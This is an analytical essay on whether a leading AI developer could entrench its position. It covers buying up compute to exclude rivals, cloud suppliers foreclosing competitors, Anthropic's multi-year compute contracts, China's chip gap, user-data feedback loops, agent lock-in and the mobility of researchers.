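Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD compete in AI chips, but they all rely on TSMC and the same three memory makers. If TSMC has no spare capacity, making more Google chips may mean making fewer Nvidia chips. A developer that wanted to deny its rivals compute would do best to buy up manufacturing capacity and memory, which have few sellers and take years to expand.

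### Buying what a newcomer needs

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a monopolist will often outbid a newcomer for something the newcomer needs, such as a patent, even if the monopolist has no use for it. The same reasoning applies to compute.

In the market from Dixit's example, the leader and a newcomer would each make $9 billion before training costs, and the newcomer would keep $3 billion after paying for training. Without a rival, the leader would make $20.25 billion before training costs.

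The newcomer would therefore pay at most $3 billion above the normal price for the capacity it needs. The leader would pay up to $11.25 billion to keep it out, the profit it would lose to competition. Even a newcomer with a finished model would lose the auction, because it could bid only up to $9 billion. The leader can outbid the newcomer whenever *M* − *D* > *D* − *F*, where *M* is the leader's profit alone, *D* is each company's profit when they compete, and *F* is the newcomer's training cost. This usually holds, because competition pushes down prices and two rivals together earn less than one monopolist.

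The leader's advantage shrinks when several suppliers have capacity to sell. This market has room for only one newcomer, but that could be any company, buying from any supplier, so the leader has to buy every suitable block of capacity to keep a rival out. If there are three blocks, the leader pays $3 billion extra for each, or $9 billion in total, which is still worthwhile. With four blocks, the total is $12 billion, and the leader would do better to accept a rival.

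Suppliers can raise the leader's cost further by waiting to sell. Once the leader has bought every block but one, the last seller can demand almost the full $11.25 billion, because the earlier purchases are useless without that block. Each supplier would therefore like to sell last. A single supplier such as ASML could demand the same amount from the start. The newcomer stays out in either case, but much of the monopoly profit goes to suppliers.

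The leader also needs a use for the capacity it buys. A block large enough for the newcomer's 3 billion units costs $9 billion at the normal price of $3 a unit, before any premium. If the leader left the block idle, excluding a newcomer would cost $12 billion even if only one block were for sale. Exclusion pays only if the leader can put most of the extra capacity to use, either in its own work, such as research, or by renting it to companies that don't compete with it. Such uses are easiest to find in a shortage.

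Shortages also end, and to keep rivals out the leader then has to buy the new supply too. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, today's largest site will have less than a third of the capacity of the largest one a year from now. Sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record at different times, so no developer has kept even the lead in single-site capacity. Several of the rivals a leader would most want to exclude, including Google and Meta, also own their data centres and can decline to sell.

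Anthropic's accounts show that it is short of compute for its own use. It spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended prospectus quoted by Rijo. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated that compute and infrastructure took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. A company buying chips to keep them from others would probably have reserved cheaper ones earlier instead of buying the most expensive ones at short notice.

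If Anthropic and OpenAI outbid everyone else for chips, as Patel expects, smaller developers could be priced out even if nobody meant to exclude them, and the effect on them would be much the same as if it were deliberate. But two buyers with similar budgets would still be bidding against each other, so neither could buy up most of the supply cheaply.

### When the supplier also sells a model

ASML, TSMC and the memory makers don't compete at the model frontier, so they have no model of their own to favour. Google and SpaceX do compete there, as do Amazon and Microsoft to a lesser extent. Any of these four could try foreclosure, which means keeping rivals out by denying them an input or offering it on worse terms.

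Refusing to supply a rival costs a cloud company the profit from renting to that rival, but some of the rival's customers may switch to the cloud company's own model. Suppose Google earns $5 billion a year in profit by renting chips to another developer. Without those chips, the developer would lose $20 billion a year in sales, and Google would capture a quarter of those sales at a 60% margin. By refusing, Google would gain $3 billion and lose $5 billion, so it would keep supplying its rival.

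In a shortage, Google could rent the same chips to another customer at the same price, so refusing the developer would cost it nothing and the full $3 billion would be gain. The developer's best defence is to have other suppliers. If it could replace four-fifths of the lost capacity from them, it would lose only $4 billion of sales and Google would gain $600 million, which might not be worth the trouble with customers and regulators.

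A supplier can also put a rival at a disadvantage while still selling it compute. It might give its own researchers the newest chips, deliver capacity a few months late or raise prices when a contract ends. Outsiders would struggle to tell this apart from the ordinary delays of building data centres. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn enough about its business to inform their own strategies.

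These companies also own shares in Anthropic, so they have a reason to protect its value. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. At Anthropic's November valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion, a 12% stake would be worth about $180 billion. If refusing to supply Anthropic cut its value by a tenth, the stake's owner would lose about $18 billion, far more than the gain in the example.

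### What Anthropic bought

Anthropic has made multi-year commitments to several of these suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, taken from the amended prospectus of 2 November. The Broadcom figure comes from an earlier draft that Reuters saw and KSL described in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

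| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the deal can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
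| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Google chips due from 2027 to 2031 | Only if one side defaults |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |

Anthropic also plans to take more of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. The three cloud minimums make up about 31% of its total commitments.

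The long contracts restrict the suppliers as well as Anthropic. Amazon has promised capacity into 2036, so it could not cut Anthropic off for competing successfully without breaking its contract. The contracts protect Anthropic less well against late delivery. Anthropic can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives, but cancelling doesn't replace the missing chips. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

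Anthropic is most exposed through its agreements with SpaceX, which trains its own models and from early 2027 could withdraw all the capacity it supplies within months. Once SpaceX has delivered all of that capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense averaged about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter.

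Replacements might not be ready by then. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments are conditional or terminable, in some cases because a supplier still needs financing, a site or a permit. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027. One agreement, worth $34.9 billion, ends if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building.

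Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on any one supplier. It has worked for years on software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it has also begun leasing dedicated data centres through partners, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. With these data centres, Anthropic doesn't have to rely on the cloud companies' buildings and schedules, but it still depends on the chip designers and TSMC.

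### Why rivals supplied it

SpaceX had chips it was struggling to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other sites. SpaceX kept training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting out "select compute capacity" to others, according to a prospectus passage reproduced by Willison (2026). The original rental price was $1.25 billion a month.

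The short notice period suited SpaceX too. Elon Musk, who runs the company, wrote that it was "our request, not Anthropic's". SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that if the agreements ended, the shortage would make it easy to rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Foreclosure is cheapest for a supplier in that position, because it loses little by ending the contract.

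SpaceX has since come to depend on the money. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Google also rents compute from SpaceX for $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Together the two customers provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Musk has warned SpaceX engineers that renting out chips might pay better than developing new AI with them. In November he said Anthropic could want another ten gigawatts (IBTimes UK, 2026, *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*).

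Google's reasons for selling to Anthropic are probably different, since it has a frontier model to protect. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, and each large order for TPUs helps Google compete with Nvidia. Google also knows that Anthropic can buy from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so if it refused to sell, those companies would probably take much of the revenue and Anthropic would stay in business. Competition among suppliers protects a developer better than any one supplier's goodwill, but that protection would weaken if a few suppliers merged or left the market.

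Several suppliers have also bargained for a share of their customer's success. Amazon agreed in April to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash. If it did so for five years, it would owe about $1.54 for each dollar borrowed.

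The suppliers also hedge. The investment firm InterCapital lists Amazon as a $50 billion investor in OpenAI's March funding round and Nvidia as a $30 billion one. Suppliers do better when several strong developers bid against one another, because a single dominant developer would also be a dominant customer that could force down the price of chips and data centres.

### Do chip and cloud companies hold the lasting power?

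Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues in a December 2026 analysis that compute and chip providers win however the AI market develops. He combines uncertainty about how interchangeable models will become with uncertainty about how much capital it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains besides compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
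| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that sell applications or reach users directly |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Application developers, to a degree |
| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialist fields | Low | Companies with valuable data in a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and the technology giants |

In the Generic AI scenario, models are cheap, like medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, most of the value goes to whoever owns the infrastructure. In Specialized Frontiers, there are many small frontiers, each in its own field. Only Big AI, in which every generation of models needs more compute, data and money than the last, would justify the current valuations of frontier developers.

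The scenarios make a good case that developers' profits are less secure than their suppliers', because everyone needs chips, whether they train a new model or run a free one. But many suppliers can fail even while their industry does well. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted mass failures among the more than 200 specialist cloud companies. He competes with them, so his forecast isn't neutral. Still, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing that might become unavailable.

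A glut of chips would be a harder test of the claim, because Gahntz's two variables don't include the balance between supply and demand. Cloud companies could lose heavily on chips they couldn't rent out at a profit, as investors did on fibre-optic networks. ASML and TSMC would sell less for a while, but a glut would not enable anyone else to make new chips.

Lasting power therefore seems most likely at the stages of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers, and those suppliers have good reasons to sell to several developers. Google is the main exception because it designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, so it would be the frontier developer most able to use compute to exclude the rest. Yet it is paying a rival $920 million a month for extra capacity, so it does not control enough compute for its own needs.

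### China's smaller supply

China is an example of what happens when developers have far less access to advanced chips than their rivals in the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

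Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips and that its computing equipment uses 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which would be only about 12% of what Colossus 2 has today. Huawei's output, one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, is better evidence of a national gap than this comparison of two sites, because China could spread its chips over more places.

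China seems to have nearly half as much data-centre power as the United States but a much smaller fraction of the advanced chips, because American export controls restrict what Huawei can make and buy. Electricity does not explain the gap in chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026. The comparison is rough, because those totals include data centres that do ordinary computing and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

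Memory is the tightest constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times Huawei's in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would provide less computing power per gigabyte.

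Despite all this, the best Chinese models are only months behind the closed frontier. Chips rented abroad help explain this, as do distillation and efficient training. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays an estimate that remote access to foreign clouds gives China the equivalent of one million H100s this year, about 12 times the capacity at Horinger, and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with much less compute than their American rivals, but nobody has seen how they would do without the chips they rent abroad.

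## Do users and their data make a lead reinforce itself?

A developer can rent chips from several suppliers, but it cannot easily buy the records of how people use a rival's products. Those records could turn a small lead into a growing one. The leader has more users, so it collects more data, which it uses to improve its model and attract still more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, give the example of Google Maps, which attracts more drivers because its traffic predictions improve as more drivers use it.

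*Contested Ground* (2025) lists network effects and data loops among the forces that can tip an internet market towards one firm. In a summary of the study, Harvard D3 notes that chatbots don't connect their users to one another as social networks do, so the data loop is the likelier route to dominance in AI.

### When a small lead tips the market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two firms that take turns to improve their products. A firm with a share *D* of the users pays this much to raise its quality by *x*:

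*k* × *x*²/2 + *d* × *x* × (1 − *D*)

Here *k* measures how hard improvement is in general, and *d* measures how much user data matters. A firm with a share *D* of users pays *d*(1 − *D*) per unit of quality for its first small improvement. If *d* is 0.8, a firm with 60% of users pays 0.32 and its rival pays 0.48. Once the leader has 90%, it pays 0.08 and the rival pays 0.72.

Prüfer and Schottmüller proved that for almost any initial difference in quality, one firm eventually takes the whole market and the other never recovers. How soon this happens depends on *d*. Both firms have customers as long as the quality gap lies between −1 and 1, a range of 2. For them to share the market for *T* turns, the initial gap must fall within a range narrower than 2/(1 + *d*/2*k*)^(*T*/2). With *k* = 1 and 20 turns, that range is at most 0.07 wide if *d* is 0.8, so almost any lead is decisive. If *d*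 is 0.1, the range could be as wide as 1.2, and a new technology might arrive before either firm took the whole market.

After the market tips, both firms almost stop innovating, because the loser knows the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader faces no threat. Frontier developers are spending more on research every year, so their market hasn't tipped yet.

The result also depends on quality having no upper limit. If there were one, the leader would slow down as it approached the limit, and the other firm could catch up. The model leaves out price competition, which gives a newcomer another way to win customers.

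Hagiu and Wright's model includes prices. Firms may sell below cost because each customer they win today helps them improve their product later. A newcomer wins if its product is better by more than the incumbent's advantage in learning, counting what both firms can still learn. A newcomer with less data can win if it will eventually learn more, since it can afford to offer early customers a bigger discount.

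How much an incumbent gains from having more data depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose data can add at most $10 a month to what a customer would pay, and the incumbent has learned from ten million users while a newcomer has learned from one million. If every user adds the same amount, the incumbent's product is worth $9 a month more. If the first million users teach a firm 90% of what there is to learn, the difference is only $1.

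Hagiu and Wright add in *Is knowledge power?* that the advantage is small if data goes stale quickly, or if rivals can find substitutes for it or copy the improvements it leads to. It lasts longer where rare cases matter, as in driver-assistance systems, because a firm needs a great deal of data to see enough of them. AI agents may be similar, because even rare mistakes add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step job without a mistake about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so about 95% of the time.

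### Has the loop worked for ChatGPT?

OpenAI has had the most users to learn from. Its chatbot had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 61.3% of chatbot use and Google's Gemini had 14.6%, according to *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper by Abbott and Marar from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Yet Google had taken first place in Epoch AI's capability ranking that November. Google is an imperfect test of whether a rival needs as much user data to catch up, because it also has data from Search and YouTube. Anthropic is a better test, since it reached the frontier with far fewer consumers than OpenAI and no search engine.

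A better model also seems to do little to attract users, at least among consumers. Gemini's share rose only from 13.4% to 14.6% between September and December 2025, although Google released the top-ranked model in November. When users switch this slowly, a better model brings its developer less new data, and a company can keep most of its users after losing its technical lead.

### Four kinds of data

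Whether data protects a leader depends on which data its model needs.

| Data | Who can get it | Do more users help? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone able to collect it from the web | Hardly |
| Licensed data | Anyone able to pay, unless the licence is exclusive | Only by bringing in money |
| User conversations | The company that runs the chatbot | Yes, but less and less |
| Records of agents at work | The company that runs the tool, and partly its model supplier | Yes, perhaps for longer, because the work varies so much |

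Abbott and Marar argue that data is not currently a barrier to entry. Newcomers can collect public text, license private collections or generate synthetic data, and dataset owners gain by selling to many developers. They regard the price of data as a capital cost, which investors will fund like any other. In their view, a cost is a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than government intervention would.

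That definition is useful for deciding whether a government should act, but a cost can keep rivals out even if no intervention would help. The argument is strongest for data that is for sale. Even then, a leader might pay more for an exclusive licence than a newcomer could, for the same reason it can outbid a newcomer for chips. And few companies would sell their users' conversations to a rival.

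Goldstein and Salib doubt that user conversations are worth much, and expect the benefit of each new user's data to shrink and eventually turn negative. They cite GPT-4o, which became sycophantic in April 2025, as a sign that too much training on what users like can make a model less useful.

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that reinforcement learning has changed what developers need. The model practises on problems in environments that engineers build, and a program checks the results. An engineer might give it faulty software, along with tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. The model can make millions of attempts without any customers. Success then depends on devising good problems and rewards, and they call user data "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

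The training of one Chinese model family suggests that a developer with no users could still produce training data for agents. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists about 320,000 items of such data, of which 230,000 were at least partly synthetic. To teach web development, the team collected good web pages and worked backwards to the requests that might have produced them.

### Real work as the scarce data

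Goldstein and Salib concede that user data may matter again as developers train models for a wider range of tasks. They imagine a model learning to be an electrician by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. Training software agents already raises a similar problem, because real jobs are messier than the ones engineers invent for training.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, shows how real use differs from benchmarks. Benchmarks mostly test whether an agent can fix something in one attempt. In these sessions, people most often wanted to understand existing code, and they kept correcting the agent until the result was acceptable. The agents asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and developers can't easily use a test suite to teach a model when to ask.

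Corrections from users can be valuable. *Echo* (2026) trained a code-completion model on the changes users made to its suggestions, and the share of suggestions they accepted rose by ten percentage points. That is a large gain for a product already in use, but it is limited to one narrow task and does not show that the same data would push a frontier model's general ability ahead of its rivals'.

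A follower can also obtain records of this kind without a large customer base. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) reports that benchmark-style data missed the complexity of real work. KAT-Coder's developers therefore ran early versions of the model inside existing coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and collected the results. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a way to get more use from a small supply of records, by using the public SWE-chat records to build simulated users for other models to practise with. Rivals can also copy some of the leader's improvements through distillation.

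Simulated users can only be as varied as the people they imitate, so they may be weakest on the rare cases where the leading company's records help most. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) argues that market power increasingly comes from shaping who will generate and receive data in future, more than from owning a large stock of it. This argument applies better to agents than to chatbots. A company whose agent handles much of the world's accounting would see new tax rules, software faults and customer complaints before its rivals. But it could learn from them only as far as its customers allowed, and businesses often forbid suppliers from training on their data.

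### Memory, defaults and personal agents

Lock-in can protect a company even if what it learns from its users doesn't improve the product for others. An assistant that remembers a customer's projects and preferences is more useful to that customer than an equally capable one that starts from nothing. If that memory is worth $6 a month to the customer, a rival has to charge $6 less or offer a product that is better by the same amount, and this gap grows as the customer keeps using the assistant.

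Hagiu and Wright call this within-user learning. It gives a company no advantage with people who have never used its product, unless the company also learns things from existing customers that help new ones. In their model, the winning firm earns less from within-user learning than from learning that benefits everyone. Customers foresee that they will become tied to the firm and that they would benefit from a stronger rival later, so the firm has to offer them a better price.

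Personal agents, which shop, book travel and send messages on a person's behalf, could make it much harder still for users to leave a provider. All the major AI companies have released one since mid-2026, according to *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026), which summarises a report by the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. A customer who changes agents may have to reconnect email, calendar, payments and dozens of other services, and give the new agent the information the old one had.

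Colville is mainly concerned that Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products that people already use. He counts 29 such products for Google, including Android, Gmail and Maps, and 18 for Microsoft. Google can also put its agent in front of customers who never chose it. A company whose agent controlled most purchases could charge shops high commissions or favour businesses that paid for placement.

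Default placement has a mixed record so far. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, reports that Gemini's app grew from 450 million to 750 million monthly users during 2025. But Microsoft had sold only 15 million Copilot subscriptions for its 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats, and Copilot's share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% in July 2025 to 11.5% in January 2026. Being built into Word did not make up for a product that people liked less. If defaults become decisive, they will favour Google over OpenAI and Anthropic, which own no phone operating system or major browser.

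### How readily customers switch

The evidence on switching is mostly indirect. Besanson reports that Anthropic's share of business use of language models through programming interfaces rose from about 12% in 2023 to 32% by April 2026, ahead of OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Businesses were evidently willing to choose a new supplier. But the market grew so fast that many may have been buying AI for the first time, and the figures do not distinguish customers who left OpenAI from those who added Anthropic as a second supplier.

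Microsoft is a clearer case of a customer adding a supplier. It built Copilot on OpenAI's models, then began offering Claude in one of its Copilot products in September 2025 and extended the choice to Excel, Word and PowerPoint in March 2026. Smaller companies can also use several suppliers through services such as OpenRouter.

Customers who use several models are less locked in, and they also weaken the data loop because each developer sees some of their work. Goldstein and Salib note that even strong network effects need not produce a monopoly if customers can easily use several products or switch between them. Agents may make both harder, because businesses are likely to build more of their software around one model's particular features.

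### A supplier that competes with its customers

Some frontier developers compete with their largest customers. Anthropic sells access to Claude to makers of coding tools such as Cursor, and competes with them through Claude Code. It could give those customers slower responses or fewer features to push programmers towards its own tool.

Besanson models one provider that sells model access to several identical application companies and also runs an application of its own. The provider first sets the access price and the quality of service for itself and for its rivals. The rivals then decide whether to enter, and consumers choose among the applications by quality and price. The provider gives its rivals worse service than its own product if

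*a* × *m* × *S* × (1 − *S* + *s*) > *p* × *r* × *e*/*q*

The left side measures the gain to the provider's own application. It depends on how much an application's quality depends on the model service (*a*), the provider's margin on its own application (*m*), that application's market share (*S*) and each rival's share (*s*). The right side measures the access fees at risk. It depends on the access price (*p*), the chance that a rival enters (*r*), how strongly that chance depends on service quality (*e*) and the quality that rivals receive (*q*). The provider therefore has the most incentive to give rivals bad service when it earns a lot from its own application and little from selling access, and when rivals have no other supplier.

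Besanson also estimates the size of the difference in service on a scale from 0 to 1, and puts Google highest at 0.27. He calls the figures illustrative, but they don't follow from his formula. With his values for Google (*a* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4 and 20 rivals), the left side of the formula is at most 0.084 at any market share, while his values for the other quantities make the right side at least 0.19. The formula therefore implies that Google would have no reason to degrade its rivals' service. The logic of the trade-off still holds, but the ranking of companies is weak evidence.

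A two-period version of the model is more relevant to lasting dominance. The provider offers good service at first, so that application companies build their products around its AI model. It then lets the service deteriorate until they are just short of leaving. If an application company could make $5 million a year with another supplier but would have to spend $2 million to switch, the provider can push the company's profit down to $3 million. A company that foresees this may keep a second supplier from the start, or never enter the market.

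The provider can also reserve its best model for chosen partners. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 12 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Besanson estimates excluded 95% of its paying customers. The partners included two competitors, Google and Microsoft. The model's hacking ability was a plausible safety reason for restricting it. Besanson argues that ordinary competition does not erode the advantage from withholding a model, but this conclusion follows from assuming a single provider. With several frontier developers, a rival can end the advantage by releasing an equally good model.

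Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic favours Claude Code over its customers' tools. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.7, some developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so. Besanson notes that a shortage of capacity could produce the same pattern. He proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own application and its programming interface for several months, then comparing speed and errors.

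The model leaves out one reason a provider might want to displace its customers. The owner of a coding tool sees whether a programmer kept, changed or deleted the code the AI wrote, while a company that only supplies the AI may see little beyond the requests and its own answers. A developer that took over the tool would gain the kind of corrections that helped Echo. The main protection against this is customers' ability to switch to another developer's AI, so the danger is greatest if one developer is already well ahead.

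## Can a developer keep its lead by keeping its people?

A developer can keep its chips, data and contracts for years, but its researchers can resign and take what they know with them. Much of that knowledge never appears in a paper, such as how to spot early that a training run is going wrong, or which shortcuts work on small models but not on large ones.

To keep a method secret, a leader has to retain everyone who understands it, while a rival may need to hire only a few of them. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, puts annual attrition among engineers at large technology companies at 9%. If 30 people understand a method and each independently has a 9% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that all 30 stay is 0.91³⁰, or about 6%. The leader's actual odds of keeping the method from rivals are better, because colleagues often leave together and many leavers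 don't join a rival.

The costs also favour the rival. In the earlier example of a leader that spent $1 billion trying ten ideas, knowing which one worked saved a rival $900 million. The rival could pay one researcher $50 million to join and still save $850 million. Matching that offer for all 30 researchers would cost the leader $1.5 billion, more than it spent on the research.

### California's ban on non-competes

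Many American states let employers use non-compete agreements, in which staff promise not to work for a rival for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce most of them since 1872, and since 2024 its ban has also covered agreements signed in other states. The main exception lets the buyer of a business stop its former owners from competing with the business. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are based nearby.

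The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's ban on non-compete agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley pulled ahead of Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where courts enforced them. In his view, the ban made possible the Californian culture of changing jobs that others had credited for the Valley's success. Each company would have preferred to keep its own staff while hiring other people's, but none could use non-competes to do so, and know-how spread through the whole district.

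The economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of this argument in 2006 with monthly American survey data. College-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the industry average. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests a statewide cause. But Californians in other industries did not change jobs unusually often, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Michigan, which accidentally repealed its own ban on non-competes in 1985, provides better causal evidence. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that after the repeal, inventors there changed employers about 8% less often, relative to inventors in other states that did not enforce non-competes.

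These two studies measure job changes, not the knowledge that people carry. Fallick and colleagues used a model to weigh the effects of job-hopping, which moves people quickly to the company with the best new design but gives each company less reason to invest in knowledge that employees may soon take elsewhere. They judged that the benefit probably outweighs the drawback in computing but not in most other industries.

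California does protect trade secrets, so a researcher may not take code or documents to a new employer. That protection is hard to enforce when the secret is a sense of which experiment to try next, but companies do sue. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and that Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates.

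Elsewhere, developers have more freedom to restrict staff. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. The lead in AI can change several times in a year.

### Developers founded by leavers

Anthropic is the most successful developer founded by people who left another. Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed, according to Contrary Research. The table compares Anthropic with some later companies.

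| Developer | Founded | Where founders had worked | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Briefly topped a public leaderboard in March 2024 and is now among the leaders |
| xAI | 2023 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others | Reached the top three within 17 months and led for four weeks in 2025 |
| Mistral | 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Behind the leaders |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | OpenAI | Released its first model in July 2026, behind the leaders |
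| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | Google DeepMind | Raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round |

Only Anthropic and xAI have reached the frontier. Korinek and Vipra saw xAI's rise as a sign that the market was contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few founders could meet that condition as easily as xAI's Elon Musk, and both companies started before frontier training cost billions of dollars. But Anthropic took about three years to reach the frontier, and Thinking Machines has had less than two, so it is too early to conclude that new developers can no longer get there.

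Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also shows that losing staff can hurt a newcomer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes its model of that name as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Four co-founders left within a year, according to Axios, and one of them, Lilian Weng, reportedly returned to OpenAI. By November a third of the team had left, some for Meta, as Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The company was nonetheless preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion. According to an earlier report, which Dina (2026) relays in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, Nvidia would supply about half the money. Suppliers such as Nvidia benefit when several developers bid for chips, so they may keep such companies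 alive longer than other investors would.

### Pay and retention

Pay rose sharply in mid-2025, when Meta was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that by November 2026 Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month.

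Even at these rates, a leading developer spends much less on staff than on compute. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, it would spend about $500 million a month on them, compared with the $3.3 billion a month it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. It could afford large raises to stop people leaving.

Money alone has not kept people at Meta. Axios reports that several of its expensive recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the paper on Llama, Meta's first major language model, still worked there in August 2025. Anthropic declined to match Meta's offers, and Amodei said several Anthropic employees had refused even to talk to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

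The table's retention estimates come from SignalFire, as Fortune (2025) reported them, and cover people hired over the previous two years. The hiring estimates come from Zeki Data, a British company whose analysis Nolan (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Recent hires retained, 2025 | Research and engineering hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
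| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

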